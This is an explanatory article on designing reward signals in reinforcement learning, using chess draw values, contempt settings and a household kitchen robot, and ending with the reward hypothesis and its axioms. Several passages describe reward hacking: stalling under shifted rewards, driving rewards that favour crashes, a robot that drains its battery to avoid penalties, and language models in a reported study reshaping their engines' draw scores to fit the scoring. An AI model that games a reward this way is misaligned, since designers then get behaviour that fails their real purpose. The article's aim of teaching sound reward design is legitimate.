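# Designing reward signals for goals that have no obvious numerical form

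## What a reward signal is and what it has to do

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, guided only by numbers and never shown the correct move. After the program acts, it receives a number, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program's behaviour to increase the future total. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, call this number the reward and treat it as the definition of the task, so the rule that assigns rewards determines what counts as doing well.

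The user has to supply that rule, as Murphy (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning*. For some goals this is quick. A chess program can receive +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and -1 for a loss, and the laws of chess determine which has happened. For other goals nobody knows the right rule in advance. Sutton and Barto use a household robot to illustrate a goal that is hard to turn into rewards.

The examples from here on are a chess player and a household robot that clears a kitchen after dinner. A chess game ends in one of three results, and both players agree on which. When the robot finishes, the kitchen is more or less clean and some number of glasses are unbroken, and the people who live there may disagree about how well it went.

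### One short game

The theory describes every task as a loop between an agent, which is the learner, and its environment, which is everything the agent cannot change at will. At each step, the agent receives a description of the current situation and chooses an action, and the environment then returns a reward and a new situation. Steps can vary in duration. In chess, a step is the agent's move plus the opponent's reply, because the opponent is part of the environment.

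The shortest possible game of chess is enough to show how a reward signal works. In this example, the agent plays Black and receives a reward of 0 for every move and +1 for checkmate.

| Step | What the agent faces | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White has moved the f-pawn one square | e-pawn forward one square | 0 |
| 2 | White has moved the g-pawn two squares | queen to h4, checkmate | +1 |

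A trajectory is the complete record of situations and actions. This one has two steps, while one in the kitchen would cover a whole evening's work. The reward function is the rule that computed the last column from what happened on the board. The return is the sum of the rewards over the whole run, here 0 + 1 = 1.

Reward and return are easy to confuse. The pawn move earned 0 because the game was not yet won, but the queen could not have got out without it, so the reward doesn't measure how useful the move was. Even experts make this mistake. *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a set of lecture slides by Knox, describes a study in which reinforcement learning experts wrote reward functions for a small simulated world with food and water. In the study, 83% of the experts ranked the situations from pleasant to unpleasant and gave each a matching number, without working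 out what those numbers would add up to over a run.

A policy is the agent's way of choosing an action in each situation. Formally, it assigns a probability to every available action, so a half-trained policy for Black might play the queen move nine times in ten. Learning changes the policy but not the reward function. Sutton and Barto place the reward computation outside the agent, even when the hardware for it is inside the robot's body, because they argue that it defines the task and so the agent must be unable to change it.

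### Return and expected return

For a run of n steps with rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, the return is

G = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

A designer may also multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, so the sum becomes r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + ….

No agent can simply choose its return. Opponents vary, plates slip, and the policy itself may involve chance, so one policy produces different trajectories on different runs. What an algorithm can work on is the expected return, the average over all possible trajectories, with each one weighted by how likely the policy makes it:

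J(π) = Σ P(τ | π) × G(τ)

Here π is the policy, τ is a trajectory, and the sum runs over every trajectory that could occur. Maximising expected return means looking for the policy with the highest average return.

Suppose one chess policy wins 50 of every 100 games, draws 30 and loses 20. With rewards of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and -1 for a loss, its expected return is 0.50 - 0.20 = 0.30. A more cautious policy wins 40, draws 55 and loses 5, so it ranks higher, with an expected return of 0.35, although it wins less often. If the reward is instead 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, the expected return is the probability of winning, and the first policy ranks higher, with 0.50 against 0.40. Builders of real systems have had to make this choice. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing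 against itself. Its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, played only Go, treated every game as won or lost, and maximised the probability of winning. Chess has draws, so AlphaZero maximised the expected result instead.

### The goal, the rule and the measure of success

A designer has a goal in mind, writes a reward function, and later judges the trained policy by some measure of success. In conversation, people tend to call all three "the objective", which hides how they can diverge.

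In an exercise by Sutton and Barto, a designer wants a robot to learn to escape a maze. The reward is +1 for getting out and 0 at all other times, with no discounting. After a while, the robot stops getting better at escaping. The problem may be the reward, since an escape after ten steps has the same return of 1 as an escape after ten thousand. The designer wanted the robot to escape quickly, but the return doesn't depend on speed. A reward of -1 for every step spent in the maze would fix this, because the return would then equal minus the number of steps taken.

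A task metric is a measure of success kept separate from the reward and used to judge the trained policy. AlphaZero's developers used Elo, the rating scale of tournament chess, and a 100-game match at one minute a move against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs. AlphaZero passed Stockfish's Elo rating after four hours of training. The training returns could not have shown this, because AlphaZero trained by playing against itself. One side's gain was the other's loss, so the average return over both sides was 0 at every level of skill.

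Returns are also a poor measure for comparing reward functions that different people write for the same task. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked eleven practitioners to tune a reward function for Lunar Lander, a simulated landing craft. The reward is a weighted sum of eight features of the flight. Because each participant chose the weights, a return of 200 could be excellent under one reward function and poor under another. The researchers therefore trained agents on every finished reward function and measured the share of 125 test flights that ended with at least one leg on the landing pad. Six participants had seen a running score of how well their weights matched an expert's preferences, and their reward functions averaged a success rate of 0.63, compared with 0.20 for the other five. The size of the gap is uncertain with such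 small groups, but the success rate made it possible to compare the reward functions.

A careful designer checks both the return and the task metric. If both are low, the algorithm has probably not learned to collect the reward, and more training or a better algorithm may help. If the return is high but the task metric is low, the agent is reward hacking, which means it collects reward through behaviour that fails the designer's purpose. More training will make this worse. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined eight papers on learning to drive and found that only three reported the return. Most compared their policies on other measures, so readers could not tell whether a car crashed because it had learned badly or because the reward function rewarded bad driving. Knox and colleagues would like the return and the main measure of success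 to be the same wherever possible, as they nearly are in chess.

### When a reward function is aligned

An aligned reward function ranks trajectories, and gambles between them, as the people concerned rank them. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) define the reward function's ranking by return, so one trajectory ranks above another if its return is higher, and one gamble ranks above another if its expected return is higher. A gamble, as in decision theory, is a lottery that assigns probabilities to consequences, such as a 40% chance of a win and a 60% chance of a loss (*Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

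The definition includes gambles because an agent in an uncertain world cannot choose a trajectory directly. It chooses a policy, which makes some trajectories more likely than others, so choosing between two policies means choosing between two gambles.

Chess shows how much this adds. If the three results came with certainty, any numbers that put a win above a draw and a draw above a loss would rank them correctly. Now let the player choose between forcing a draw and launching an attack that wins four times in ten and otherwise loses. Here are three reward functions, all with the results in the right order:

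| Reward function | Win | Draw | Loss | Expected return of the attack | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | 0 | -1 | -0.2 | draw |
| B | +10 | 0 | -1 | +3.4 | attack |
| C | +5 | +3 | +1 | +2.6 | draw |

A and B rank all sure results the same way but lead to opposite choices about the attack. A and C rank every possible gamble the same way, because C is A doubled with 3 added. Muslimani and colleagues prove that multiplying all expected returns by a positive number and adding a constant never changes their ranking. The ranking of gambles therefore depends on where the draw falls between the loss and the win, not on the size of the numbers alone. The draw is halfway up from the loss in A and C, but only one eleventh of the way up in B. Where it should be depends on what the player needs from the game.

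The designer has to add the constant once per game. If they add 3 to the reward on every move instead, a sixty-move loss under A returns 179 and a ten-move win returns 31, so the best policy is to stall. Knox notes that shifting every reward by the same amount is harmless only when all the trajectories available to the agent have the same length. Chess doesn't meet that condition, and neither do most tasks that end when the job is done.

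Outside chess, a reward function that ranks gambles wrongly can hurt people. In Knox's example, a car that arrives safely gets a return of 10, one that stays parked gets 0, and one that crashes gets -50. These returns put the three outcomes in the right order. But a trip with a 90% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of crashing has an expected return of 9 - 5 = 4, which ranks it above staying parked, and hardly anyone would get into that car. The return for a crash would have to be below -90 for staying parked to rank higher. Some published reward functions for driving get even the order of the outcomes wrong. Of nine that Knox and colleagues could check, seven gave a higher return to a drive that crashes halfway than to a car that never leaves its parking space.

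Muslimani and colleagues consider it too narrow to call a reward function aligned whenever its best policy is the one people would want, because an agent that learns on the job spends much of its time following policies that are far from the best. Training also often stops short of the best policy, and which mediocre policy the household gets then depends on how the reward function ranks them.

The definition assumes that the people concerned have a ranking at all, that it is consistent, and that a household of four can be treated as sharing one. It also leaves open whether an aligned reward function is a good one to learn from. Sutton and Barto describe experiments in which agents with limited time, information or computing power came closer to the designer's goal by pursuing a different one. They give taste as an example from nature. Animals cannot sense the nutritional value of most foods,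 so they evolved to seek certain flavours instead, a stand-in that works tolerably until the food supply changes. A robot's designer may also use a stand-in, but still needs some statement of the real goal to check it against.

### The order of the work

Knox acknowledges that there are no established best practices for writing an aligned reward function, but sketches a procedure. The designer looks for the simplest set of measurable quantities that separate better results from worse ones, called outcome variables, and combines them in a weighted sum. The designer then adjusts the weights until the sum ranks gambles the way people do, and evaluates the result. The designer may return to an earlier step after learning something in a later one.

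Designing a reward takes a few more steps for the chess player and the kitchen robot. The designer starts by assigning values to outcomes, which is quick in chess. For the kitchen robot, the designer must first consider whether everything a household wants can be expressed as a single sum, as Sutton and Barto's "reward hypothesis" holds. If it can, the designer has to find things to measure, set their weights, and decide how far ahead the robot should look. A robot that learns too slowly may need extra rewards for progress. If nobody can write down the rule for giving rewards, a model can learn it from people's judgments. The designer then tests the reward and usually revises it.

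## Giving numbers to a win, a draw and a loss in chess

A complete reward function for chess gives +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, -1 for a loss, and 0 for every move before the end. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* used these numbers in 2017, and they are still in use. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, built on them to train a strong program in two and a half days on one eight-GPU machine. The values of the win and the loss only set the scale, but the designer has to decide what a draw is worth, and what a game that never finishes is worth.

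### Why one line is enough

Most of the reward design for chess is easy. A program can determine the result from the final position, so nobody has to judge how well the game went, and in an ordinary game every player prefers a win to a draw and a draw to a loss. Only the result matters. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, gives the example of the queen, which a player protects only because it helps to win. Every position before the end can therefore have a reward of 0, although some designers add rewards for captured pieces to speed up learning.

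With no other rewards and no discounting, the return of a game equals its final score. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) defines it this way for a program that plays without looking ahead. If W, D and L are the chances of a win, a draw and a loss, the expected return is

J = W × (+1) + D × 0 + L × (-1) = W - L

or the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. Some programs display all three chances. The sample output in Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020), which describes this feature in an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, has 395 wins, 324 draws and 281 losses per thousand. The expected return is 0.395 - 0.281 = 0.114.

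If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as -1, a certain draw and an even chance of winning or losing both average 0, so a single number can't distinguish them. Braun's network therefore predicts the chances of a win, a draw and a loss separately. The search, the part of the program that looks ahead, subtracts the chance of a loss from the chance of a win, while training keeps all three chances.

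As in the maze, a reward based only on the result doesn't depend on speed, so a win in 30 moves and a win in 130 both return +1. In *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric*, Schmidt, Moran and colleagues (2020) point out that programs trained on such a reward often play slack moves once victory is certain, and occasionally lose their advantage. They studied the problem in a small game in which two chess kings on a 3-by-9 board each try to capture the other or reach the far side. Agents trained on +1, 0 and -1 took a long time to unlearn moves that let games against a perfect opponent run into the time limit. Even at the end of training, they did not hold out as long as possible in lost positions. Agents whose reward for a win shrank with the length of the game learned perfect play quickly, but the comparison favours them because the researchers graded every agent with that same reward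 function. Slack moves do little harm to a player who only wants the tournament point, but a player who wants quick wins needs a different reward.

### The same reward on another scale

Tournaments award 1 point for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. Adding 1 to each of the values +1, 0 and -1 and halving the result gives these numbers. The expected return becomes W + D/2, which equals (1 + W - L)/2 because the chances W, D and L add up to 1. For the position in the sample output, that is 0.395 + 0.162 = 0.557. Both scales rank policies in the same order, so a designer can use either.

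The choice of scale can change a program's play if the designer discounts later results. Braun's search multiplies values by 0.99 for every ply (one move by either side) so that the program prefers quicker wins. Suppose it can have a draw in 10 plies or a certain win in 100. On the +1, 0, -1 scale, the win is worth 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, and the draw is worth 0, so the program plays for the win. On the tournament scale of 1, 0.5, 0, the win is still worth about 0.37, but the draw is worth 0.5 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.45, so the program takes the draw.

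Discounting pulls every value towards 0, which means a draw on the signed scale and a loss on the tournament scale. Braun notes that a delayed loss becomes less negative on the signed scale, which gives a losing player a reason to hold out. On the tournament scale, a loss is worth 0 however late it comes. Braun could not establish that discounting made the program stronger.

### What a draw is worth

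Keep the win at +1 and the loss at -1, and call the value of the draw d. A player can force a draw, or play on with a chance p of winning and 1 - p of losing. Playing on has an expected return of p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1. This equals d when

p = (1 + d)/2

This value of p is the indifference point, the probability at which a gamble between a better and a worse outcome is worth the same as a sure middle outcome. With d = 0, it is 50%. A designer can also work backwards by asking a player what probability p of winning would make them give up a sure draw, then setting d to 2p - 1. The method relies on some assumptions about how people rank gambles, which the next section examines.

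Take a position in which the player can have a sure draw or a gamble that wins 45% of the time and loses 55%:

| Values of win, draw, loss | Sure draw | Gamble | Better choice | Indifference point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, 0, -1 | 0 | -0.10 | draw | 50% |
| 1, ½, 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | draw | 50% |
| 3, 1, 0 | 1 | 1.35 | play on | 33% |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.45 | play on | 0% |

The 3-1-0 system, which gives three points for a win, one for a draw and none for a loss, comes from football. *Beyond Search-Imitation* mentions that events such as the Bilbao Chess Masters have used it to discourage quick draws. On a scale from -1 for a loss to +1 for a win, this system values a draw at -1/3. Scoring 1 for a win and 0 for anything else values a draw at -1, the same as a loss, so any chance of winning, however small, justifies giving up a draw.

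In most real positions, playing on can also end in a draw. The comparison is then between W + dD - L and d, and a little algebra shows that playing on is better when

W / (W + L) > (1 + d)/2

Only the share of wins among the decisive games matters. In the sample output that share is 395/676, or 58%, so the player should accept a sure draw only if d is above about 0.17.

A player who needs only a draw in the last round to secure first prize should set d, the value of a draw, at +1, and a player who must win should set it at -1. Qi (2026), in *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess*, found unusually few draws among top players in March 2026. Qi attributes this partly to the Candidates Tournament, which selects the challenger for the world title and makes a win worth much more than a draw.

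Schmidt and colleagues tried to spare the designer from choosing these numbers by asking only for a ranking of outcomes. Their agent's reward was based on the fraction of recent training games that had ended worse than the current one. In chess, a draw would be worth more when losses had been common in recent games, so its value would depend on those results and not on a number the designer chose.

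### When both players dislike draws

If a win is worth +1, a draw 0 and a loss -1, the two players' rewards add up to 0 in every game, so chess is zero-sum. On the tournament scale of 1, ½ and 0, they always add up to 1, which works just as well. Under the 3-1-0 system, they add up to 3 in a decisive game but only 2 in a draw, and no rescaling can make those totals equal.

Scoring games 3-1-0 breaks a shortcut in search. A program looks ahead by building a tree of possible continuations and carrying the values of the final positions back to the current one. Braun's program reverses the sign of a value at every ply, which works only if whatever is good for White is equally bad for Black. Under 3-1-0 a draw is worth -1/3 to White, and the reversal turns it into +1/3 for Black. The search would then favour draws when choosing Black's moves, although a draw is worth -1/3 to Black as well. A program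 that uses 3-1-0 has to store either a separate value for each player or the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss, from which it can calculate the value for whoever is to move.

Self-play also becomes less reliable when the rewards are not zero-sum. In a two-player zero-sum game, if each side's strategy is a best reply to the other's, each strategy earns at least the same expected return against any other opponent. This is a large part of why a program can become hard to beat by practising against itself. The guarantee doesn't hold if a win scores 3 points, a draw 1 and a loss 0. Two copies of a program in an even position get 1 point each from a draw, but if they play wildly and each wins half the time, they average 1.5, so their returns can rise by half without either copy playing better chess.

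A designer can change the value of a draw and keep the game zero-sum by giving d to one player and -d to the other. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) describes a setting like this, where d is the value of a draw for White. Setting it to 0.0 gives ordinary scoring, while -1.0 gives the scoring of Armageddon, a tiebreak game in which a draw counts as a win for Black.

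Draws are a problem even under zero-sum scoring. If both copies play well enough to draw every game, every return is 0 and the learning algorithm cannot tell good moves from bad. *GameSmith* (2026), a study of language models that learn by self-play on computer-generated games, notes that this happens in tic-tac-toe. It included a game only if at least 25% of test games between two simple programs were decisive, and the draw rate stayed between 3% and 15% during training. Draws are harder to limit this way in chess. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, had a strong program play itself with little randomness in its choice of moves and counted about one decisive game for every twenty draws. Lowering the value of a draw would produce more decisive games, but it would also change the goal.

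### Contempt

In chess programming, "contempt" is a setting that makes a program avoid draws against opponents it should beat. The setting can lower the value of a draw, which changes the program's goal, or it can assume a weaker opponent, which changes the program's estimate of how likely each result is but leaves the goal the same.

Stockfish once had a setting measured in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. In January 2018 the developer Stéphane Nicolet set its default to 20, explaining that it kept the program from simplifying too quickly when it was very slightly behind (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20180123-1326*). Against an older version about 130 Elo points weaker, the gain rose from zero at a setting of 0 to 30 points at a setting of 40. Nicolet removed the option in June 2021, noting that the developers had tried hard to make it work with Stockfish's newer neural-network evaluation,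 without success (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20210621-2058*). They tested the removal in two long series of games, and 93% of the 45,168 games in the series with more thinking time were draws.

The developers of Leela Chess Zero had a similar disappointment with the adjustable draw value they added in 2020, which had little effect on the openings the program chose. They also ran a training experiment using only Armageddon games, which suffered because White so rarely wins from the starting position when strong programs play each other. Their 2023 version instead adjusts the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. Sadler, in *setting up wdl contempt for leela in nibbler*, describes how a user tells the program that the opponent is rated, say, 400 points lower, and the program looks for sharper play. For a game that White must win, the developers recommend both entering the rating difference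 and setting the draw value to -1.

*Proof Number Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Kowalski, Doe and colleagues, 2023) directly tested the choice of draw value in Awari, a board game where draws are common. The program combined ordinary tree search with a method that tries to prove a forced win. That method has only two possible results, yes or no, so it does not distinguish a draw from a loss. When the program also skipped positions it had already settled, its win rate against a standard program fell from 49.8% to 40.6%, which the researchers attributed to the number of draws.

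They then added a second proof, that the player can at least avoid losing. The program could now recognise a guaranteed draw, and it took one whenever its estimate of the position, on a scale from -1 to +1, fell below a threshold called the contempt factor. The researchers tried six thresholds in matches of 1,000 games. The best was around 0, and it raised the win rate by 3.6 to 6.3 percentage points over a program that ignored guaranteed draws. This agrees with the formula, because the researchers counted a draw as half a win, which corresponds to d = 0.

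Joshi's search-contempt changes the assumed opponent but keeps the value of a draw the same. In ordinary tree search, the program keeps improving its guess at the opponent's best reply throughout the search. In search-contempt, it stops doing so after a fixed number of visits to a position. It then picks the opponent's replies at random, in proportion to how often it had tried each one by then, while it keeps improving its own moves. The program therefore favors positions in which a hasty opponent would make mistakes.

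With a limit of about five visits, decisive games became roughly as common as draws. Programs usually get this variety by choosing their own moves more randomly, which weakens their play. Joshi played the two approaches against each other over 100 games, using settings that gave both the same share of decisive games in self-play. Search-contempt won 37, drew 46 and lost 17, a lead of about 70 Elo points, though an estimate from 100 games could be off by 50 either way. Joshi expects the method to make training much cheaper but did not test this by training a program from scratch.

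The effect was larger when the opponent was weaker. In games where the program started without its queen against a fixed opponent, ordinary search won 35% of games with 800 positions examined per move, but only 25% with 20,000. With more search, the program assumed better replies, which the opponent did not find. Search-contempt won 58% of games with 800 positions and 82% with 20,000.

Qi proposes changing the rules instead. Under ordinary rules, a player can claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time. Qi would count the game as a loss for White if White caused the repetition, and leave all other draws unchanged. The game stays zero-sum, but a repetition caused by White scores -1 for White instead of 0. In games that Stockfish played against itself at equal strength, the draw rate fell and Black's wins rose more than White's. Penalising both players for repetition increased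 White's advantage, because Black relies on repetition to escape from bad positions.

Some of Qi's runs also set White's contempt to +50 and Black's to -50. Qi cites Stockfish 18, but the developers had removed the contempt option years earlier, so those settings may have had no effect. The runs with contempt at 0 are unaffected.

### Games that run out of time

Training runs contain a fourth result, the unfinished game. *Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the value assigned to it can matter. The researchers had language models play chess against weakened versions of Stockfish and improve without retraining. After every 16 training games, the model read the records and revised a library of notes and programs for use in later games. The researchers allowed 20 revisions and tested each version on separate games.

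The researchers scored a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. An unfinished game counted as a loss, whether the model used up its 64 calls or its text allowance, a tool timed out, or the model returned no move. A game that reached 300 plies (150 moves by each side) also counted as a loss, whatever the position on the board. They chose this rule deliberately. The instructions for each game mentioned the 64 calls and told the model to maximise its score, but did not mention the 300-ply limit.

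Claude Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic, wrote a chess engine. After the sixth revision, the engine played a game as Black that reached the limit and scored 0. In the next revision, Claude changed the engine's score for a draw. From ply 170, the engine rated a draw as highly as being 60 centipawns ahead, and this figure rose to 900, about the value of a queen, by ply 280. Close to the limit, the engine would therefore accept a draw even when it was most of a queen ahead.

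Raising the score of a draw near the move limit makes sense under the researchers' scoring. A draw was worth half a point throughout, but as the limit approached, the chance of delivering checkmate in time shrank, so every other position was worth less than it looked. An engine that measures positions in pawns ignores the number of moves left, and the higher draw score corrects for that. In ordinary chess, accepting a draw when a rook ahead at ply 280 would be a mistake, since the player can simply go on and win. The model had adapted to a slightly different game, in which a win has to come within 150 moves.

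The change was still in place eleven revisions later, in a test game that the model played as White. From ply 227 the engine relied on the raised draw values and kept the position level until Stockfish made a mistake on move 124. The engine won by checkmate on move 136. Singh and colleagues credit the win to Stockfish's error and say that the new rule kept the game going until then. Over the whole experiment, the model's score in test games at the harder setting rose from 37.5% to about 73%, but the model also made many other changes, and one game is not enough to tell how much this change contributed.

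Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, changed its draw values for a different reason. In three training games it had reached a draw by repetition from a losing position and earned half a point each time. It then made its engine's draw score depend on who was ahead:

| Engine's rating of the position, in centipawns | Score given to a draw |
|---|---|
| behind by 250 or more | +120 |
| behind by 80 to 249 | +40 |
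| within 79 of level | 0 |
| ahead by 80 to 249 | -40 |
| ahead by 250 or more | -90 |

The engine was losing a test game as Black and first tried to repeat the position. Later, when it rated itself 663 centipawns behind, it gave away its queen with check. White's king took the queen, which left Black in stalemate, with no legal move and not in check. The game was therefore a draw, and the engine earned half a point.

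The engine did not need the bonus to choose stalemate over a certain loss, because a draw scored at 0 already beats a position scored at -663. The bonus matters when the alternative is a line that the engine rates as level or slightly better. There is some reason to doubt such ratings when the engine has just misjudged its way into a lost position. As with Claude Fable 5, the reward for a draw never changed, and the model altered only how the engine pursued it.

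GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, responded badly to the same scoring. It kept losing games by running out of calls, and by the last revision its notes included an instruction to play the first move on the list of legal moves without comparing others. It then played the first listed move about 65% of the time in test games, up from under 20%. In one game this lost it a knight on move 3 and allowed checkmate after move 13. The scoring gives 0 for a loss by checkmate, the same as for an unfinished game, so playing faster helped only in games that the model would not have lost anyway. The model still ran out of calls in some games.

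### Every ending needs a number

Counting an unfinished game as a loss suits an agent that plays against a fixed opponent. In self-play, both sides would lose, so the game would no longer be zero-sum. Schmidt and colleagues counted unfinished games as draws, which keeps the sum at zero but rewards a losing player for stalling.

When a game reached the limit, Braun estimated who would have won. To compare ways of estimating this, Braun continued some games past the limit and checked each estimate against the real result using the Brier score, a measure of squared error where lower is better. A simple count of the pieces scored 0.491 early in training and 0.388 later, while a fresh search of the final position scored 0.444 and then 0.193. When the continued game had a winner, the search had favoured the eventual winner more than 98% of the time. However, the search estimate comes from the program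 being trained, so any errors in it feed back into the training.

Letting the program resign hopeless games saves computing time, but a mistaken resignation records a loss where the game would have been a draw or a win. Braun disables resignation in a fifth of all games to count how often resigning would have been a mistake. The program may resign only when its position looks hopeless enough that, with 95% confidence, no more than 2.5% of resignations would be wrong.

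When a language model plays chess, a game can end in ways that the laws of chess never needed to cover. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) rewards a model for each move it proposes. The reward is +1 for correctly identifying checkmate and -1 for an illegal move, unreadable text or a false claim of checkmate. Any other legal move gets between 0 and 1, depending on how much worse it is than the best move according to Stockfish. If Stockfish fails twice in a row to evaluate the move, the reward is 0.1. That is the normal reward for a move that loses about 276 centipawns, so during a failure the best move on the board gets as much as a serious blunder. This does little harm if failures are rare and unrelated to the move, but it would matter if some kinds of move made failures more likely.

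In much software, a reward that nobody has set defaults to 0, so an ending the designer forgot, such as a crash, still receives a number. A crashed game then counts as a draw on the +1, 0, -1 scale and as a loss on the tournament scale of 1, ½, 0. Although both scales rank finished games the same way, only the first gives a losing agent a reason to crash the program.

The kitchen robot has far more of these endings. Its battery may run flat, someone may switch it off, or it may get stuck behind a door before it finishes. Suppose the designer gives it +1 for a clean kitchen and -1 for each broken glass, but forgets to score evenings that end early, so they count as 0. A clumsy robot that breaks two glasses on average when it cleans does best by running down its battery before it touches anything.

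## Deciding whether the goal fits in one number

Reinforcement learning assumes that the preferences behind every goal are consistent in certain ways. Without that consistency, asking a chess player which gamble would be worth a sure draw would not give a usable answer. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) lists the conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold, rather than confirming or rejecting it outright. A designer can therefore check whether a particular goal meets those conditions.

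Chess passes easily, since most players can rank gambles between its results. A household may fail on any of the conditions.

### Four conditions on preferences

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the first four conditions in the 1940s. In the table, A, B and C are gambles over whole evenings, and an evening that is sure to happen counts as a gamble with one result. A ≿ B means A is at least as good as B, and A ~ B means they are equally good. The expression pA + (1 - p)C means getting A with probability p and C otherwise.

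| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | For any A and B, either A ≿ B or B ≿ A, or both |
| Transitivity | If A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C |
| Independence | A ≿ B exactly when pA + (1 - p)C ≿ pB + (1 - p)C, for any C and any p between 0 and 1 |
| Continuity | If A ≿ B ≿ C, then for some p, pA + (1 - p)C ~ B |

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences meet all four conditions if and only if each outcome can be given a number u such that the preferred gamble always has the higher expected u. The numbers are unique except that one can multiply them all by the same positive number and add the same constant to each, as with the two scoring scales in chess.

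Completeness fails if the household can't compare two outcomes. Suppose nobody can say whether losing a grandmother's bowl is worse than a month of dirty pans. This is different from finding them equally bad, because then a single clean pan would make the month of dirty pans preferable. People who can't compare the two would still be unable to after such a small improvement, but a reward function still assigns a number to each outcome.

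A household's preferences can violate transitivity even if each member's preferences are consistent. Say Ann ranks a spotless kitchen first, a quiet evening second and an early finish third. Ben's order is quiet, early, spotless, and Cem's is early, spotless, quiet. By majority vote, spotless beats quiet, quiet beats early, and early beats spotless. No set of scores can match this circular ranking, so the designer needs a method other than majority votes to combine the residents' wishes.

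A preference for fairness can violate independence. Suppose the robot has time for one errand, and the household is indifferent between Ann's (A) and Ben's (B) but would rather toss a coin than let the robot pick. Since A ~ B, independence requires ½A + ½B ~ ½B + ½B = B, so the coin toss can't be better than simply doing Ben's errand. One way to avoid the conflict is to describe the outcomes more fully, so that "Ben won a fair toss" and "the robot chose Ben" count as different outcomes. The designer should do this sparingly, because with enough redescription any preference can be made to satisfy independence.

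Continuity fails if some outcome is so bad that no chance of it is acceptable. Suppose a clean kitchen is worth 1, a dirty one 0, and a house fire F. If the household would accept at most a one-in-a-million chance of fire in exchange for a clean kitchen instead of a dirty one, then F is -999,999. If they would refuse any chance of fire, however small, no number is low enough for F. People often keep gas hobs even though they say no chance of fire is acceptable, so the designer should ask about specific probabilities before concluding that continuity fails.

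Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky have shown that people's choices often violate the conditions. Bowling and colleagues answer that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of whoever pursues it, so someone who chooses inconsistently may still have a consistent goal. This only partly helps a designer, who has to learn the goal from those people's choices and answers.

### What rewards over time add

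The four conditions let us assign a number to a whole evening, but the robot receives its rewards one step at a time. Splitting the number up is easy if the reward may depend on everything that has happened. If h is the history so far and h·t is the same history followed by one more step t, the reward for that step can be the change in value, u(h·t) - u(h). These changes add up to the value of the whole evening. But the designer needs a complete record of the evening so far to compute this reward, and most learning algorithms are designed for a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

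Bowling and colleagues show that Markov rewards require a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference. It concerns what happens when the same step t comes before two different continuations, A and B. In terms of preferences alone, it reads

1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) B ~ 1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) A

In terms of value, this is the same as

u(t·A) - u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) - u(B)]

Here γ(t) is a discount factor that can vary from step to step. Putting t before the two continuations can shrink the gap between them but cannot widen or reverse it.

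Their theorem is that preferences satisfy all five conditions if and only if there are a Markov reward r and a discount γ such that expected u ranks all gambles correctly, where u is 0 for an empty history and otherwise

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

Applying the formula repeatedly gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) and so on, which is the usual return with a variable discount. The designer can double every reward without changing the preferences, but can't add 3 to each, for the same reason the chess player stalled. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to words in a language. A reward of 7 means nothing alone, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they give the same preferences.

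The goal of having a household robot help Ann and Ben equally breaks the fifth condition. Suppose an evening's value is minus the absolute difference between the number of times the robot helps Ann and the number of times it helps Ben. Helping Ben once and helping Ann once are both worth -1, so the gap between these continuations is 0. If the robot helps Ann before each continuation, Ann then Ben is worth 0 and Ann then Ann is worth -2. The gap is now 2, which no discount factor can produce from 0.

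The theorem also covers the usual case, in which the goal belongs to a designer rather than the agent. The conditions then apply to what the designer observes, which may include things the agent cannot detect. For example, a resident can reward the robot for not leaving a smell of bleach even if the robot has no sense of smell.

### Two chopping boards

Two years earlier, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had approached the question from the side of behaviour. They imagined a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must convey it to an agent, Bob, using only rewards. They considered three things Alice might mean by a task:

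- a set of acceptable policies, with every other policy unacceptable
- a ranking of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked
- a ranking of trajectories of a fixed length, which may also have gaps

The third allows tasks such as reaching the goal safely in under thirty steps or, failing that, reaching a halfway point in under twenty. Abel and colleagues proved that, for each of the three, some combinations of task and environment have no Markov reward that works.

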